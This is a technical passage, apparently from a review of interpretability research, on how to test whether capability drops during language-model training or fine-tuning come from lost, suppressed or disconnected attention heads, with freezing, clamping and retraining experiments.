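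In the 410-million-parameter model, using mature weights for the suppressing head closed 67.9 percent of the gap. Also using mature weights for eight heads that promote the right name raised that share to 88.1 percent. The model at step 2,000 therefore also lacked mature versions of other useful heads.

At step 2,000, the suppressing head in Pythia needed different weights, not just a stronger output. Multiplying its output by 16 raised the logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535, and accuracy reached just 36.3 percent. In GPT-2 XL, boosting heads by no more than a factor of two had been enough to fix the model's bracket errors.

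Poor inputs also probably don't explain most of the head's inactivity. With its mature weights, the head worked fairly well on the inputs the model supplied at step 2,000. Inserting those weights raised the logit difference by 1.602, while inserting the head's mature activations raised it by only 0.583. If poor inputs were the main cause, the activations should have helped more than the weights. This evidence is not decisive, because a mismatch between the two checkpoints could have weakened the effect of the activations. A control head with an output of similar size raised the logit difference by only 0.013 in the same test.

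#### How the two causes combine

Replacing the copying heads' outputs closed 18 percent of the gap between step 2,000 and the end of training. Adding this to the 35 percent from the suppressing head would be wrong, because the researchers measured the two effects in separate experiments. Both changes reduce the lead of the repeated name, so their effects may overlap or reinforce each other. Making both changes in the same model would show how much of the gap they explain together.

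Later in training, the copying heads were no longer consistently harmful. Replacing their outputs with the same kind of average had a much smaller effect, which was not always positive. The reversal was clearer in a broader experiment, where the researchers replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name in layers 3 to 5. This raised the logit difference by 0.953 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.123 at the end of training. Replacing the residual stream with random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects, so the change came from removing the original information.

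The same intervention improved the model at step 2,000, though anyone who had tested only the finished model would have expected it to make the model worse.

The copying-and-suppression explanation applies to the three Pythia models, but Dahiya and Blondin found related patterns elsewhere. On prompts that give the capitals of two countries and then ask for the first again, accuracy fell from 56.7 percent at step 512 to 8.3 percent at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7 percent by the end. A head that later lowered the wrong capital's score had almost no effect during the dip. Subject-verb agreement showed no such reversal.

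The researchers don't know why copying develops first in Pythia, although the training data may be responsible. They trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols, where the right answer was usually the last symbol but occasionally the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on the sequences where the middle symbol was right, then recovered. In another experiment, they mixed naming prompts into ordinary text. When these prompts made up 5 percent of the training sequences, accuracy on new names dipped to 45.7 percent and later reached 90.3 percent. At 30 percent there was no dip. So a common rule that is wrong for a minority of cases can be enough to cause a temporary failure, at least in small models.

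### A head with changed inputs

A head can look damaged because of a change several layers earlier. Dahiya and Blondin showed this in the finished 160-million-parameter model by replacing the output of the first feed-forward block with its output on a similar prompt that contained no repeated name. The prompt and the weights of head 8.9 stayed the same, but the head's attention to the second mention fell from 93 to 68 percent. In the larger models, the suppressing head's attention fell from 34 to 16 percent and from 53 to 28 percent.

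They then passed the change directly from the feed-forward block to the head and kept every other input as it was. The head's attention did not change, so the whole effect must have travelled through components in between. A researcher who tested only the direct connection would have wrongly concluded that the block did not affect the head.

The same thing can happen between two checkpoints. If f(θ, x) is the output of a head with weights θ and inputs x, the test for changed inputs is to compare

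f(θ_B, x_A) with f(θ_A, x_A)

This test runs both versions of the head on the inputs from the working checkpoint. If the outputs match, the head is intact for the task, and any remaining difference in f(θ_B, x_B) must come from changed inputs. The test doesn't require the rest of the failing model to use the result, so it can work even where a transplant fails. It can still mislead if the model has changed the directions in which it stores information and the head has adapted. The newer head may then work well only on the newer inputs.

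To find the source of the change, the researcher can restore earlier layers in the failing checkpoint one at a time. Measuring the head's attention to the expected position as well as the task score helps, because the attention may recover while a later fault keeps the answer wrong. If no single layer restores the attention, the researcher should try several together, because the information may reach the head by many routes.

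### An output that later layers no longer use

A model can also keep the right information and fail to turn it into the right answer. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied this with a transformer that had memorised facts about fictional people. They divided the facts into two sets, then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers resembled those in the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, then partly returned as training continued, although the model never saw those facts again. Over a longer period, recall of the first set slowly declined.

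Because the model had no chance to relearn the facts, they must have survived the collapse. To find out what had hidden them, the team built a simpler network that behaved in the same way. Fine-tuning moved the internal vectors for all the old facts in nearly the same direction. If h is the vector for one fact, u the common direction and s the size of the shift, the score of a possible answer y becomes

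w_y · (h + s·u) = w_y · h + s·(w_y · u)

where w_y is the vector that the network uses to score y. (This leaves out normalisation, which makes the effect stronger.) The first term still favours the right answer. The second is the same for every fact and favours the kind of answer that is common in the new data, so the old answers lose. Even at the lowest point of the collapse, most facts in set A still had the right answer in first place among the answers from their own half of the vocabulary.

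Removing the part of the weight change that caused the shift restored almost all recall in the simple network, even with the fine-tuned output weights still in place. Subtracting the shift also eliminated the collapse in the transformers. Palit and colleagues report that removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model.

When the new answers resembled those in both sets, however, recall of both declined slowly and steadily, without a collapse and recovery. The experiments also concern stored facts and don't identify any attention heads. But a similar shift could also hide the output of an intact head. On the naming task, for example, it might lower the logits of all the names equally. If the right name's probability collapses while the logit difference stays the same, the head that selects between the names is probably still working.

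Another possible test is to freeze most of the failing model and retrain only its last layers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a drop often reflects a loss of "task alignment" rather than knowledge, and that the first steps of training on a new task can cause this loss. They found that freezing the bottom layers during this training reduced the problem. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) claims that fine-tuning only the output layers can be enough to recover. If so, the frozen layers must still supply what the task needs. But the retrained layers may also learn part of the task, so the researcher should retrain the same layers in a comparable model that never had the ability, as a control.

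### Abilities that fine-tuning covers up

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), an early study of small models, Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that an ability that seemed lost after fine-tuning was often still there. They trained transformers on several tasks, including counting how often the letter "a" occurred in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a", so the model could still get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

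Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the original task, sometimes severely. But when Jain and colleagues had used a low learning rate (which controls the size of each weight update), removing just 5 to 15 neurons largely restored that accuracy and made the model worse at the new task. In most cases, a simple classifier could also still recover the number of "a"s from the model's intermediate layers. They describe the change as a "wrapper", a small addition that alters the result of an ability the model still has, though a higher learning rate did more damage.

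They also retrained the models on the original task. A model can always relearn a task, so the speed of recovery means little without a control, and they used a model that had learned to count "b" from the start and then had to learn to count "a". The fine-tuned models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if they had often seen the second task in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if they had rarely seen it. The control needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The evidence for a hidden ability is therefore much stronger for the models that had often seen the second task.

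The team repeated the test with models that wrote short children's stories. They trained some models to include plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop. After fine-tuning with one method, 12 percent of the stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, 56 percent of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31 percent of the control's.

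Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the team judged only about 16 stories each time. The difference after 30 steps would then be nine stories versus five, or about 1.5 standard errors. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

#### When suppression turns into loss

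An ability that survives early fine-tuning may still disappear with much more of it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial language and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its grammatical rules. The models soon stopped generating text that used the missing rules. When those rules appeared in a prompt, the models could still use them to predict what came next, and they lost this ability only after many times more training.

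The two changes seem to have different causes. At first, the training data consistently push the weights in one direction, away from the missing rules, so with a learning rate η, the distance the weights move in t steps is roughly proportional to η·t. Once the model has adapted, the updates mostly reflect random variation between batches of data. Random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η·√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

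If this is right, a model trained at a third of the learning rate should take three times as long to stop using the missing rules but nine times as long to lose the ability to interpret them. The team's results at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

They found a similar sequence in a small model that had learned English and French and was then trained only on English. Its French output failed before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after that. If they resumed training on French before the deterioration, the model recovered it immediately. If they waited longer, it relearned French much less well. So reviving an ability with brief retraining at an earlier checkpoint doesn't show that the ability is still intact at the failing one.

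There is less evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer particular code formatting styles, and saw the two stages only in limited cases. The 7-billion-parameter model that gave bad medical advice is a clearer case of a covered ability, since three examples in its prompt restored most of the safe answers without retraining. But changing the advice a model gives is different from damaging a skill such as programming.

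Repairing a larger model doesn't always show that the ability had survived, either. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes adding small networks to fine-tuned models while keeping the models' weights frozen. The repaired models reached 93.4 percent of the original models' average score on general tests. The added networks may have supplied some of the missing ability, so the recovery is weak evidence that the fine-tuned weights still contained it.

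#### What slow relearning means

Quick recovery compared with a suitable control is good evidence that an ability survived, but slow recovery is poor evidence that it was lost. *DETER* (2026) compares ways of making a model bad at predicting medical text and measures how much fine-tuning on such text it takes to undo each one. Models put through a standard unlearning method after pretraining needed about as much fine-tuning as a baseline model trained without the medical text. Models in which the developers suppressed medical text during pretraining needed even more, and at the largest size they needed nearly fourteen times as much as the unlearned models.

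A model can therefore relearn a subject more slowly than one that never studied it. The paper suggests that suppression during pretraining may disrupt features that several tasks share, which the model would then also have to rebuild. Someone who relied on relearning speed alone could mistake this interference for a complete absence of the ability, or for the loss of a particular head.

Brief retraining also doesn't show which components restored the ability. To link the recovery to a head, the researcher can test for the head's role again after the model recovers. If the suspected head again reads from the same positions and writes the same output as before the drop, and retraining barely changed its weights, it was probably intact and something else had stopped it from working. If its weights changed a lot, or a different head now performs the role, the model may have learned the role again.

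## Changing the training run to test the cause

The updates that damaged a head may also have damaged something else the task needs, and that other damage may have lowered the score. A restoration test can't fully rule this out because it uses a network that has adapted to the head's absence.

To test whether losing a component caused the drop, researchers can repeat the training run while controlling that component, and compare the result with a matched run. Measuring more checkpoints of the original run is not enough. In their 2024 paper on induction heads, Singh and colleagues point out that a curve drawn from many checkpoints is only correlational evidence about training, even if every point on it comes from an ablation.

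### Freezing a head and choosing a control

The simplest change is to freeze the head, keeping its weights as they were in the working checkpoint while the rest of the model trains. A researcher can also protect the head by penalizing harmful changes to it, or clamp it by setting its attention or output to a chosen value at every step. These three methods test whether the drop still happens if the head is preserved. To test whether losing the head's role is enough to cause a drop, the researcher can suppress that role by adding a penalty on it.

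For a frozen component c, the result is easy to express as a share of the original drop:

prevented fraction = [M(B trained with c frozen) − M(B)] / [M(A) − M(B)]

In HypeNet-2B, for example, freezing the queries and keys prevented 71 percent of the drop. But freezing any weights limits what the model can learn, and a model that learns less of a new task often forgets less of an old one. A fair test therefore needs a control run that freezes an equal number of unrelated weights.

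In an invented example, fine-tuning lowers the logit difference on the naming task from 4.0 to 1.0. If the suspected head is frozen during fine-tuning, the difference ends at 2.8, so freezing it prevents 60 percent of the drop. If a control head is frozen instead, the difference ends at 1.3, and freezing prevents only 10 percent. If both frozen runs learned the new task equally well, most of the benefit came from protecting the suspected head in particular.

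As in a restoration test, the control weights should come from the same layers and have moved about as far in the original run. It also helps to compare the runs both at the same score on the new task and after the same number of steps.

The possible results are:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Freezing the head prevents most of the drop, but freezing controls doesn't | Changes to the head's weights were needed for most of the drop |
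| Freezing the head or the controls prevents about the same amount | The model forgot less because it learned less |
| The drop still happens, and the frozen head still does its job | The main cause is elsewhere |
| The drop still happens, and the frozen head stops doing its job | The head's inputs changed, so the next step is to clamp its attention or output |

The researcher also has to repeat the ordinary run from the same checkpoint, with the same data order and the same optimiser state (the running averages that many training methods use to set the size of each update). Otherwise, the restart could explain a difference between the two runs. Several seeds are better than one, because a drop that occurs in only some ordinary runs might be absent from the frozen run by chance.

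### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues used clamping to find out what must develop before an induction head can work. They trained small transformers to label an image by finding the matching example in the prompt. The networks first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which gave 50 percent accuracy. After a plateau, they quickly learned the task as induction heads formed.

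The finished circuit works in three stages. First-layer heads copy information about each image to the position of its label. A second-layer head then matches the new image with one of these copies, and finally copies the label at that position to the output. The team supplied a perfect version of some of these steps from the start of training and let the network learn the rest:

| What the team supplied | How the network learned the rest |
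|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a rapid improvement over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| All of the first-layer stage | A sharper improvement, over about 75,000 iterations |
| The first-layer stage and the matching | Smooth improvement with no plateau |
| The copying of the label | Short plateau, then improvement over about 50,000 iterations |
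| The first-layer stage and the copying of the label | Mostly smooth improvement |

They concluded that the sudden improvement comes from three parts that have to develop together, each of which the network can learn smoothly if it already has the other two. When the team increased the number of possible labels, copying the label became much harder to learn and matching did not. Increasing the number of image classes had the opposite effect. Earlier work had often treated copying as easy.

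The team then tried to get the same information from checkpoints of an ordinary run. At each checkpoint, they supplied perfect matching and measured how well the network did with the copying it had learned so far. Performance still improved suddenly from one checkpoint to another, although copying develops smoothly when the network has perfect matching throughout training. Repairing a component at each checkpoint therefore doesn't show how training would have gone if the component had worked all along.

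The same method could test for a lost head. The researcher would start from the working checkpoint, clamp the head's attention to the pattern it had there, and continue the training that led to the drop. If the score still falls, the drop can happen without the head losing that pattern.

The team tried supplying a first layer from a network that had already learned the task. The second layer learned much faster if that network had started from the same random weights as the network being trained, even though each first layer worked in its own network. This is the problem of incompatible coordinates again, and it is why the team clamped activations rather than weights.

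They also found that forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, while most other versions of this clamp had little effect. The clamp probably stopped some first-layer heads from helping to copy the label. A clamp can therefore cause a failure by blocking computation unrelated to the role under study. Clamping unrelated heads in the same layer would help detect this.

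These networks were small enough to train in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Pretraining a large language model again is far more expensive, so researchers will usually have to restart from a checkpoint saved shortly before the drop.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) discouraged one kind of attention during pretraining to test whether it was needed for grammar. They studied BERT, a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Early in ordinary training, some of its heads start to attend to grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers the grammatical sentence in each of many pairs.

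The team added a term to the training loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, added up over both directions. A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative λ encourages it. These are the average results of three runs after 100,000 steps:

| Attention between linked words | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
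|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but their result is better evidence that it helps than that grammar is impossible without it. Guessing would score 50 percent on BLiMP. The ordinary model scored 24 points above that, and the suppressed model still scored 17 points above it. They also acknowledge that the suppressed model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it needs.

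The rise in prediction loss is less informative, because encouraging the attention raised the loss even more than suppressing it did. Interfering with attention in either direction can therefore make the model worse. Only suppression lowered the BLiMP score, so that drop is more specific to suppression. None of these four versions penalised attention between unlinked words. Linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between unlinked words at similar distances would show how much of the damage came from discouraging attention to nearby words in general. The researchers accept that their penalty may have affected something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself.

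The experiment improves on comparing finished models. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not better at the task, so someone who looked only at those models might have dismissed the attention as irrelevant.

The results also depended on when the penalty ended. Suppressing the attention for 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If suppression lasted too long, the sharp rise in syntactic attention never occurred. The models did worst when the team removed the penalty while the models were in the middle of learning an alternative strategy, which began at about step 6,000. Changing the training objective at a bad moment can therefore itself do damage. If a researcher freezes or releases a head partway through training, the control run should include a similar change at the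 same step.

### In-context learning that appears and fades

The experiments on induction heads and BERT concern abilities that develop. But in 2023, several of the induction-head researchers reported that some small transformers learn to use examples in the prompt and then stop. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*.

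They again trained two-layer transformers to label images, this time with 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, each of which kept the same label throughout training. The prompt always included another example of the right class, so a network could either read the label from that example or remember which label went with the character. Both strategies work on the training data, so training accuracy alone would not reveal a switch from one to the other.

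To test whether the networks were using the prompt or memorised labels, the team swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the networks' answers matched the prompt, but later they matched the memorised labels. When the prompt used new labels that the networks could not have memorised, accuracy rose and then fell back as training continued.

The final strategy still depended partly on the prompt. The networks barely beat chance when the right label was missing from the prompt, but when it was there next to the wrong image, they chose it 98.7 percent of the time. They seemed to be using memory to choose between the labels in the prompt.

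The switch shows how a head can seem lost when its own weights still work. The induction heads in the second layer began to attend to the remembered label rather than the one beside the matching image. But the important change was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead.

Singh and colleagues showed this by combining layers from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved much as they originally had at each stage after the induction heads first formed, including the period when they followed the prompt. When they instead kept the first layer and input embeddings from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing. Someone who tracked only the second-layer heads' attention would therefore have wrongly blamed the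 second layer.

These swaps show where the change took place, but not why training favoured it. The researchers argue that the two strategies both compete and cooperate. They share the second layer, so the slow development of the memory-based strategy helps in-context learning emerge. With enough training, the memory-based strategy dominates because the first layer can't fully support both.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the data. Each class had 20 different drawings, so the image to be labelled usually differed from the example in the prompt. When they made the two images identical, the networks kept using the prompt. This is strong evidence that in-context learning doesn't fade merely because training goes on too long. It is weaker evidence about the first-layer heads, since identical images also make matching easier.

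A more direct test of the heads would be to freeze the first layer when in-context learning peaks and continue training on the original data. If the proposed mechanism is right, in-context learning should last. Freezing the second layer instead should not preserve it, because that layer's weights already work with both strategies.

### Fine-tuning inside or outside a circuit

Restricting which weights can change might also prevent forgetting in fine-tuned language models. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) identified heads that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct used to judge whether Indonesian text was positive, negative or neutral. They then fine-tuned the model to do the same in four related languages, with only 25 to 100 examples per language.

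In one version, they updated only the normalisation weights and the heads in the circuit, which averaged 63 of the model's 512 heads. In a control, they updated the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. The table gives percentages averaged over languages, amounts of data and seeds. The emotion and topic tests are other tasks in Indonesian.

| Heads updated | New languages | Indonesian sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
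|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| Circuit | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random, outside the circuit | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| All, with every other weight | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

This comparison is close to a freezing experiment, because the circuit's heads stayed frozen in the random control and were the only heads that changed in the circuit version. If forgetting came mainly from changes to the circuit, the circuit version should have forgotten much more Indonesian sentiment than the control. It lost 4.0 points, compared with 3.2 in the control and 11.1 when everything could change. Most of the protection against forgetting therefore came from updating few weights, whichever heads they belonged to. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the circuit version scored 77.0 percent on Indonesian sentiment and the random control scored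 77.1.

Yet ablating the circuit's heads, by replacing their outputs with averages, lowered the smaller model's accuracy on Indonesian sentiment by 53 percent, compared with 14 percent for random heads outside the circuit. So a head can be very important in the original model even if the changes fine-tuning makes to it aren't especially harmful. With so few training examples, the circuit's heads may not have changed enough to lose their roles, and longer training might produce a bigger difference.

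The normalisation weights also complicate the comparison. When Nur'aini and colleagues updated the circuit's heads but not these weights, the model kept 71.9 percent accuracy on Indonesian sentiment. Updating the weights as well lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, three times the difference between updating the circuit's heads and updating the random heads.

The emotion test gives more support for choosing the circuit, which did 4.1 points better than the random heads in the smaller model and 3.3 points better in the larger one. But on the topic test, the random heads did slightly better in the larger model. Both tests also measure more than forgetting. Accuracy on topics rose well above its original level, perhaps because fine-tuning taught the model to give its answers in the expected form. On the emotion test, the fully fine-tuned model was probably giving the wrong kind of answer, since its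 6.1 percent accuracy is far below chance for a choice between five emotions.

The controls with equal numbers of heads are useful because they show that the circuit isn't needed to explain how well the restricted model retains its ability on Indonesian sentiment. The test would be stricter if it also matched the heads by layer and by how far their weights moved.

Lundstrom-Imanov (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, proposes steering updates away from the old task instead. For a layer with weights W, the update is

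W_new = W − η · G · P, where P = I − U · Uᵀ

G is the ordinary gradient, η is the learning rate, and the columns of U are the main directions of the layer's inputs on the old task. If an input x lies entirely in those directions, P · x is zero, so the update doesn't change the layer's response to x.

The paper reports that Llama 4 Scout's coding accuracy fell from 79.5 to 35.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, but only to 74.8 percent with this method. That comparison doesn't isolate a circuit, because the method selects layers by how much they have changed, not by what they do for coding, and it trained only 1.62 percent of the parameters. LoRA, which trained 0.14 percent, kept accuracy at 58.4 percent without targeting any circuit. The experiment needs a control that blocks an equal number of random directions in the same layers.

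Blocking more directions also limited learning. At the strictest setting, coding accuracy was 78.1 percent, but mathematics accuracy was 61.4 percent, compared with 76.4 percent at the loosest setting. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports 35.1 percent coding accuracy after one new task in one place and after two new tasks in another. It also reports forgetting in closed commercial models after fine-tuning, although it describes testing fixed versions through their providers' interfaces.

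A better way to test whether losing a circuit caused the forgetting would be to freeze only that circuit and train everything else normally. A control run would freeze the same number of other heads. The model would keep nearly all its capacity to learn in both runs, so a difference between them would be easier to attribute to the circuit.

### Retraining a damaged model

Retraining can restore a damaged model's ability with or without bringing back the old head. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) damaged GPT-2 small by fine-tuning it on naming prompts with wrong answers. They then retrained it on the right answers and found that the old heads came back.

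In one experiment, the model was trained to give the repeated name, which was always the wrong answer. After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Head 9.9, one of the original Name Movers, now raised the repeated name's logit and lowered the right one's. In another experiment, the model was trained to give a random name that wasn't in the prompt, and the Name Movers lost their ability to copy the right name. Retraining on correct answers restored the model's performance in both cases, and head 9.9 copied the right name even more strongly than before the damage.

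The extra strength probably came from the retraining data. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the undamaged model on correct prompts, the logit difference rose to 11.56 after three epochs, and head 9.9 became stronger in that model too. Head 10.10, originally a backup, became a Name Mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. A stronger head after retraining is therefore not necessarily a sign of repair. The damage had also redirected the heads rather than deleting them, which may have made their old roles easy to relearn.

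A small study posted on an online forum had the opposite result after deleting a single weight from an early feed-forward block of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Setting the weight to zero raised perplexity on a sample of text from 17.4 to 2,884. The author then froze the model and trained a correction to the row of weights that had contained the deleted one. Training the correction for 400 steps to imitate the original model's outputs reduced average loss from 7.97 to 3.23. Loss before the deletion was 2.86, so the correction reversed about 93 percent of the increase.

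The correction spread the repair over dozens of other weights in the row, although it could have restored the deleted weight. Keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model considerably worse. The experiment tested only one deletion and one repair, and the author did not train a different row as a control. It is still a clear example of a model recovering most of its performance without recovering the original component.

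We can't tell from these two studies when an old component will return, because one redirected a model's heads and then retrained the whole model, while the other deleted a weight and then allowed only a single row to change.

A researcher who suspects a lost head could retrain the failing checkpoint with that head frozen in its damaged state, and compare this with a run that freezes a control head. If the model recovers equally quickly in both runs, it doesn't need the old head to regain the ability. If it recovers much more slowly with the damaged head frozen, repairing that head is probably the easiest way for the model to regain the ability, though the head's loss may still not have caused the original drop.
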